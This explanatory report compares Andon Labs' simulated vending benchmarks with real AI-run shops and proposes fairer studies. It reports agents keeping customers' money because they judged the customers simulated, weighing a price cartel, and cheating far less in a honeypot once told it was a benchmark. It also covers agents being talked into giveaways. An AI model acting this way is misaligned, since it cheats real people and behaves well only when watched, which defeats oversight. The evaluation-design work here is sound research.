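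Andon Labs has begun a test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI agents think of their own business ideas and compete in the real economy to make the most profit. By December 2026, several of the businesses had made between zero and four sales, and one that sells funeral programmes had lost $503. The test could show whether agents cheat real people when they have rivals to beat, but these businesses still have very few customers.

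### When a model thinks nobody is real

A more reassuring explanation for the contrast could be that agents see no harm in keeping customers' money when they believe the customers are simulated. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation.

Andon Labs doesn't accept this as a full explanation. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when the company tried to make it, although defrauding a simulated insurer would have hurt nobody either. It also called price-fixing unethical "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered a cartel that it could describe as "market stabilization". Andon Labs suspects that models learn to misbehave when training rewards it, and then look for excuses to avoid thinking of themselves as bad.

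Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depended on how easily someone could detect an act rather than on how much harm it would do. Insurance fraud is easier to recognise than a vague agreement about prices. But the model may instead have learned a firm rule against fraud and a weaker one against collusion, and one refusal isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

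When a model is aware that it is in a simulation, the results overstate misconduct if it treats the task as a game in which only the score counts, and understate misconduct if it thinks someone is grading its behaviour. Opus 4.8 once stayed out of a cartel because collusion was "probably against the rules". It might have joined in a real market where no one was monitoring it.

One experiment shows how large this second effect can be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding a line to a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With it, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The author describes the results as tentative, and the task was unrelated to shopkeeping,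 but the experiment shows that a model can behave much better when it thinks its conduct is being measured.

Models' conduct in Vending-Bench could change as they learn more about it. The instructions mention only money, but Andon Labs has published many reports of misconduct in the simulation. Fable 5.2 remembered the original paper, and 新智元 reports that it also suspected its trading partners were fake. A later model trained on the misconduct reports might guess that the company is watching for lies and cartels. Better behaviour would then be weak evidence that the model had become more honest.

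Anthropic found a similar problem in its own safety tests. The internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed that, in 43% of transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for this effect.

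An agent can also be wrong to believe it is in a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers cases where its models were told they were in a simulation but were acting on real systems. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and continued their tasks. A shop agent could make the same mistake about a customer with a genuine complaint, so simulation awareness doesn't guarantee that misconduct will stay inside simulations.

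### How to make a fair comparison

A fair test would use the same version of a model in the simulation and the real shop, with the same scaffold, memory and instructions. The agent would need equal opportunities to cheat, such as the same number of valid refund requests and the same freedom to bargain with suppliers. The chance of getting caught and the penalty would also have to be the same.

Researchers could then change one condition at a time. They might tell the agent in half of the runs that its customers are real, and check its reasoning and internal activity to see whether it believes this. In a separate comparison, they could add rivals or replace "whatever it takes" with a milder instruction. Any runs with real people would need their consent, and the researchers should repay whatever the agent wrongly keeps.

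Researchers should report each kind of misconduct as a share of the opportunities for it. Ten unpaid refunds out of ten requests are much worse than ten out of a thousand, but the total is ten in both cases. Researchers would also have to apply the same definition of a lie to simulations and real shops, which means keeping a complete record of the prices and promises the shop agent has seen.

Twelve runs of each kind would probably be too few. Researchers would need roughly 20 to 25 runs in each group to reliably detect a difference as large as the one between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. A simulated year with Opus 5.5 cost Andon Labs $476 in fees, so fifty solo runs would cost about $23,800. Repeating them in real shops would cost far more, mainly because each run would need its own premises and customers.

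## Whether simulated results predict shop results

Few models have run both a Vending-Bench business and a real one, and Andon Labs changed the model in each of its public businesses within months. Models with higher simulated scores have sometimes run real shops better, but there are too few cases to rule out luck.

### Models that ran both kinds of business

Slides from Petersson's 2026 talk show that Andon Market ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then Opus 4.7, and by 22 June Opus 4.8. TechFeed's report that Luna used Opus 4.8 therefore fits the August dismissal better than Stan's report, which named Sonnet 4.6. A photograph published by KQED shows the name Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's checkout tablet, so the model had changed again by December.

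| Model | Simulated result | Real business | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not in the first paper; its predecessor averaged $2,218 | Anthropic's office shop, March–April 2025 | Lost money |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | As above | *Wall Street Journal*, late 2025 | More than $1,000 in the red |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At most $5,478, the best average in late 2025 | Anthropic's office shops, late 2025 | Few loss-making weeks |
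| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | As above | *Wall Street Journal*, late 2025 | All prices at zero |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | More than $7,000 | Andon Market, from March 2026 | Balance falling |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Andon Market, spring 2026 | Balance falling |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Andon Market, by June 2026 | $66,612 left on 22 June |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Outside the top three in mid-2026 | Andon Café, April to early June 2026 | Lost about $6,000 before fixed costs |
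| GPT-5.5 | Third in mid-2026 | Andon Café, from early June 2026 | Slight improvement at first |

The figure for Sonnet 4.6 comes from *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the machine-written summary, and is less reliable than the others.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran Anthropic's shops with few loss-making weeks, but it gave everything away at the newspaper. Its simulated score was the same in both cases, so the difference must have another cause, probably the customers.

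The café provides the only comparison of two models running the same shop, and the model that ranked higher in simulation did better. That would happen half the time by chance. Gemini, unlike GPT-5.5, also managed the café during the opening publicity, which brought unusual demand. Petersson said the environment was so messy that it was very hard to tell which model was better.

Andon Labs already has data from Andon Market that could provide a better test. When the shop moved from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, it replaced the best model in the simulation at that time with a much weaker one. If simulated scores predict shop results, sales or margins should have fallen. The company's dashboard records daily revenue and marks which model was in use, but Petersson did not compare revenue between models in his talk. The bank balance alone would be misleading, because its largest drop was a rent payment.

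With so few models, even identical rankings in simulation and in real shops would prove little. If four models each ran a comparable shop, their ranking by profit would match their simulated ranking by chance one time in 24. With three models, it would match one time in six. The real shops also had different rents, products and customers, so nobody can rank them fairly.

### Days, messages and decisions

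Comparing breakdowns by the number of days elapsed can produce a false match. In the first Vending-Bench, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet run that ended with a complaint to the FBI lasted about 18 simulated days. Claudius began claiming to be a person about 18 days after Anthropic's shop opened. The match is a coincidence, because a simulated day and a day in an office can involve very different amounts of work.

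A year in Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 a day. Petersson's slides give the length as 2,000 turns. The two figures are consistent if each turn is one message from the agent and one reply from the program, since 2,000 turns would then be 4,000 messages.

An agent that acts every half hour, day and night, in a real shop would take 48 actions a day, or 96 messages if each action gets a reply. At that rate, it would take 31 to 63 days to reach the number of messages in a simulated year. A shop that has been open for two months may therefore have tested its agent over as many messages as a simulated year does.

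Messages are therefore a better unit than days, and Backlund and Petersson published enough of their logs to date three breakdowns by message count. The last column converts each count into days at the pace of Vending-Bench 2.

| Event in the first Vending-Bench | Message | Days at 8 to 16 messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet announces that its business is closing | 245 of 1,076 | 15 to 31 |
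| Gemini 2.0 Flash declares that its business has failed | 245 of 2,000 | 15 to 31 |
| o3-mini is typing tool names instead of calling the tools | 757 of 2,000 | 47 to 95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash notices the date on the delivery email | 1,081 of 2,000 | 68 to 135 |

The real shops are missing from this table because Anthropic gives dates for the identity episode but no message counts, and Andon Labs has not published full logs from its office machines, Andon Market or the café. The nearest figure comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, where one journalist needed more than 140 messages to talk Claudius into giving everything away. If Claudius replied to each one, the conversation had about 280 messages, close to the 245 at which two simulated agents gave up. But the journalist was trying to cause a failure, and Claudius was answering other people at the same time.

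The only published rate for Andon Market comes from Luna, which wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that it made "dozens of decisions daily", most of them without human input. If that means 24 to 60 decisions, each with one action and one reply, Luna handled at least 48 to 120 messages a day and would have matched a simulated year's message count in 25 to 125 days. Even at the slowest rate, it had done so by September. This estimate relies on Luna's description of its own work, and one decision, such as choosing a supplier, may take many messages.

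Spending on the model suggests that the real workload was larger still. Luna's tokens cost $15,744 in the 110 days to 22 June, or about $143 a day. Andon Labs paid $476 for a simulated year with Claude Opus 5.5, or about $1.30 a day. Models differ in price, and several agents share the work at the shop, but these differences are unlikely to explain all of a more than hundredfold gap in daily cost. A message in a real shop probably also involves much more reading than one in the simulation, so researchers should record tokens as well as messages.

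### What sets off a breakdown and who ends it

Most simulated breakdowns began when the agent wrongly believed a delivery had arrived. In the office shops, a delay also set off the panic over unpaid refunds, but the other two known breakdowns began differently. In one, Claudius invented a conversation with an employee who didn't exist. In the other, two agents left alone overnight wrote each other ecstatic messages. Someone who had studied only the simulation might have expected the refund panic, but probably not the other two.

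Recovery from mistakes is harder to compare because people in a shop can correct the agent. Staff at the café and at Andon Market caught some bad instructions before they did harm, and Luna acted on its own lateness policy once Andon Labs reminded it. Correction doesn't always work, though. Claudius's claims grew stranger after an Andon Labs employee told it that its colleague did not exist.

Neither public business has reported a lasting breakdown since April. This fits the newer simulated results, in which the leading models stay active all year, but it may also reflect the help the agents receive. To tell these explanations apart, Andon Labs would have to publish a record of each time a person stepped in and what the agent was about to do.

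### What one shop can reveal

Imagine that an agent fails badly in one shop out of every five. Someone who opens a single shop has an 80% chance of seeing no failure. The chance of seeing at least one failure in several independent shops is:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − failure rate)<sup>number of shops</sup>

With five shops, this is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. It takes 14 shops to raise the chance above 95%.

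The same formula can also show how high the true failure rate could be when no failures have been seen. For five runs, a failure rate of 1 − 0.05<sup>1/5</sup>, or about 45%, would still produce no failures 5% of the time.

| Shops or runs, all without failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% |
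| 2 | 78% | 36% |
| 5 | 45% | 67% |
| 14 | 19% | 96% |
| 25 | 11% | More than 99% |
| 59 | 5% | More than 99% |

Andon Market and the café have each avoided a lasting breakdown, but that would still be plausible if 78% of such shops broke down. The simulation provides better evidence, but although its runs are long, Epoch AI notes that each headline score averages only five of them. Five runs without a breakdown would still be plausible with a failure rate as high as 45%. The news site Sources reports that Andon Labs runs the simulation hundreds of times for AI developers before they release a model. If 300 runs had no breakdowns, the highest plausible failure rate would fall to about 1%, so the company may know much more about rare failures than it has published.

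These calculations assume that the runs are independent and alike. Andon Labs' seven office machines in 2025 don't count as seven repeats, because they ran on six different models and served different people. Watching one shop for longer doesn't give the same information as opening more shops, because all of its results come from the same street, staff and early decisions.

Results from one shop over a short period can also be misleading. On 15 May 2026, PYMNTS, a payments news site, published an article headlined "Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed". About six weeks later, Andon Labs announced that it had replaced Gemini after the $6,000 loss.

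An agent can give different answers to similar requests even in the same shop. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes a customer who offered to make a YouTube video about Andon Market in exchange for a discount, and Luna agreed to give a free sweatshirt. When an NBC News reporter tried the same approach to get a candle, Luna refused. Someone who saw only one of these exchanges could misjudge how readily Luna grants such requests.

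The café has had such cases too. A customer emailed Mona, then running on Gemini, saying they had a 99% discount, and Mona explained how a barista could apply it at the till. After the change to GPT-5.5, an influencer offered to advertise the café to a claimed 17,000 followers in return for something free, and Mona refused. Petersson thought GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate but sometimes too strict. That impression is reasonable, but each model received a different request, so the two cases are not a direct comparison.

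### Differences besides reality

The simulated and real businesses differ in so many ways that a gap between their results can't be explained only by one being real. Andon Market has used at least four models in nine months, and Anthropic's office shops used three. Anthropic also kept changing the scaffold, so a shop's improvement might come more from its software than from the model whose simulated score it is supposed to confirm.

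The goods also differ, so an agent that is good at buying cheap soda may not know which candles people in San Francisco want. Running a real shop also involves decisions that the simulation leaves out. When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it analysed past sales and concluded that the hours were the best possible because there had been no sales outside them. But the café had never been open at any other time. In Vending-Bench the machine is always open, so the same model could score well without having to choose opening hours.

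The goals are different too. An agent in Vending-Bench 2 only has to finish the year with as much money as possible. PYMNTS reports that Andon Labs doesn't regard Andon Market as a commercial venture, and that it opened the shop to document what agents do with real money and authority. Luna has a profit target, but its owners learn from its mistakes, so they have less reason to prevent them than an ordinary shopkeeper would.

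Finally, the simulated and real results count different costs. The simulated score includes a fee of $2 a day and almost no other fixed cost. Petersson's chart for the café leaves out fixed costs, so it is fairly comparable to the simulated score, but the balance at Andon Market in San Francisco includes rent. An agent could manage its stock equally well in the simulation and at Andon Market and still have a much worse result at Andon Market.

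### A filter or a forecast

Andon Labs' main business is testing models before their release, and it uses Vending-Bench on the assumption that the simulation can reveal weaknesses early. There is a good case for this assumption. In the first simulation, agents panicked over delays, invented crises and forgot what they had ordered, and all of these problems later appeared in real shops. Results also improved over time in both settings. Petersson recalls that the office machines didn't really work at first but "kind of worked" about six months later, while simulated scores were also rising.

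After two phases in its own offices, Anthropic thought that simulations "only get you so far". Situations arose there that nobody had thought to simulate, such as an onion contract and a disputed election for chief executive. The general improvement over time doesn't answer this objection, because newer models do better at most things. Simulated scores and shop results would rise together even if the simulation measured nothing specific to shopkeeping.

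The two views are compatible if a low score is more informative than a high one. An agent that can't keep a simulated machine stocked, with patient suppliers and free labour, is unlikely to manage a real one, but success in the simulation covers only the easier part of the job. GPT-5.5 ranked third in the simulation, and the café it took over was still losing money in November. Nobody has tested whether low scores predict failure by giving a real shop to several models that failed the simulation. Some of them might do well with a helpful clerk to correct them.

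### Field studies with parallel runs

The best example of a controlled study with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market in which agents traded on people's behalf. Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco each received a budget of $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained with one another on Slack for a week in December 2025, and nobody could step in once trading had begun.

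Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants did not learn which until they completed a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

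Anthropic assigned the models at random, so it could measure their effect. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku, a difference that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand times. Among 161 items that sold in at least two markets, Opus got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The average price was about $20. In one pair of deals between the same two people, a broken folding bicycle sold for $38 with Haiku as the seller's agent and $65 with Opus.

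The participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. What staff and visitors think of an agent may therefore be a poor way to judge its shop, yet most of the outside evidence on Luna and Mona is of this kind.

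Project Deal shows that researchers can run parallel markets with real people and assign models at random, which nobody has done with a shop. It doesn't show whether simulated results carry over to shops, because it lasted a week, had no stock to reorder, and involved friendly colleagues who had volunteered.

Andon Labs has run one parallel comparison outside retail, in which it gave four models a radio station each to run as a business. At the end of the period from 14 May to 22 June, Claude's station had roughly 60% of the listeners. Gemini's station had briefly reached nearly 70% early in June, so Gemini would have won if the comparison had ended that week. With one station per model, the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of early luck.

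### Copying a real shop into a simulation

Andon Labs has also tried to make real events repeatable. It copies a business at a chosen moment, including the agent's history of messages and decisions, and continues from there in simulation. Because that history is real, the agent has less reason to suspect a test. Petersson says the agent can't possibly tell that it is in a simulation during the first few turns.

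The company first used this to study an incident in which the Gemini radio host played a marching song associated with the Nazis. It replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time, though with so few replays, the true rate at which each would play it could still be up to 11%. The replays gave a rough estimate of how common the failure was in each model, which the single real incident could not provide.

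In his talk, Petersson started a copy of Andon Market and asked the agents whether they were in a simulation. One replied that it was running a very real store. This suggests the copy was convincing, although an agent's answer doesn't prove what it would assume when making a decision.

The method suits single decisions, such as whether to grant a 99% discount. It suits a year of trading less well, because everything after the copy, including the customers, is simulated, and the agent has more time to notice this.

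### A matched test and its cost

A direct test would use two models whose simulated scores are far apart, such as GPT-6 Sol at $14,428 and Claude Fable 5.1 at $5,422. Researchers would place 28 identical vending machines in ordinary offices and randomly assign each model to 14 of them. The models, tools and instructions would stay fixed and match those in the simulation. Staff would restock the machines, intervene only to prevent harm or illegal acts, and log each intervention.

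Before the machines opened, the researchers would publish their prediction and run each model 14 times in the simulation. They would then compare profit before fixed costs, breakdowns per 1,000 messages, and the share of discount requests each agent granted. Another 14 machines, run by people or by a simple restocking rule, would serve as a baseline, since one model could outperform the other and still run a machine badly.

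With fourteen machines per model, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in profit roughly as large as the usual spread between sites. If they swapped the models halfway through and cleared their memories, they could compare each site with itself and detect smaller differences. They would still need far more machines to compare rare failures, about 75 per model to distinguish a failure rate of 20% from one of 5%.

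The table shows the estimated cost of running 28 machines for six months. The prices for equipment, labour and supervision are assumptions, and the cost of the simulated runs is based on the range that Andon Labs has paid.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 28 runs at $104 to $810 | $2,900 to $22,700 |
| Machines | $3,000 each | $84,000 |
| Restocking | Two visits a week at $40 | $58,240 |
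| Model fees | $20 a day per machine | $101,920 |
| Opening balances and losses | $1,500 per machine | $42,000 |
| Supervision and record-keeping | One person for six months | $75,000 |
| Total | | About $364,000 to $384,000 |

The estimate is most certain for the simulated runs and least certain for the model fees in real offices. If every machine used as many tokens as Luna, the total would rise to about $1 million.

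Repeating the test with shops like Andon Market would take $2.8 million in opening budgets alone. A cheaper first step would be a "shadow copy", which Petersson recommended to executives in Lichtenberg's article. An AI runs alongside a company so that the owners can see where the AI fails. A shop's owners could compare the agent's proposed orders and prices with the manager's at little risk, but they would not learn how customers respond to the agent's prices, because customers would still be paying the manager's.
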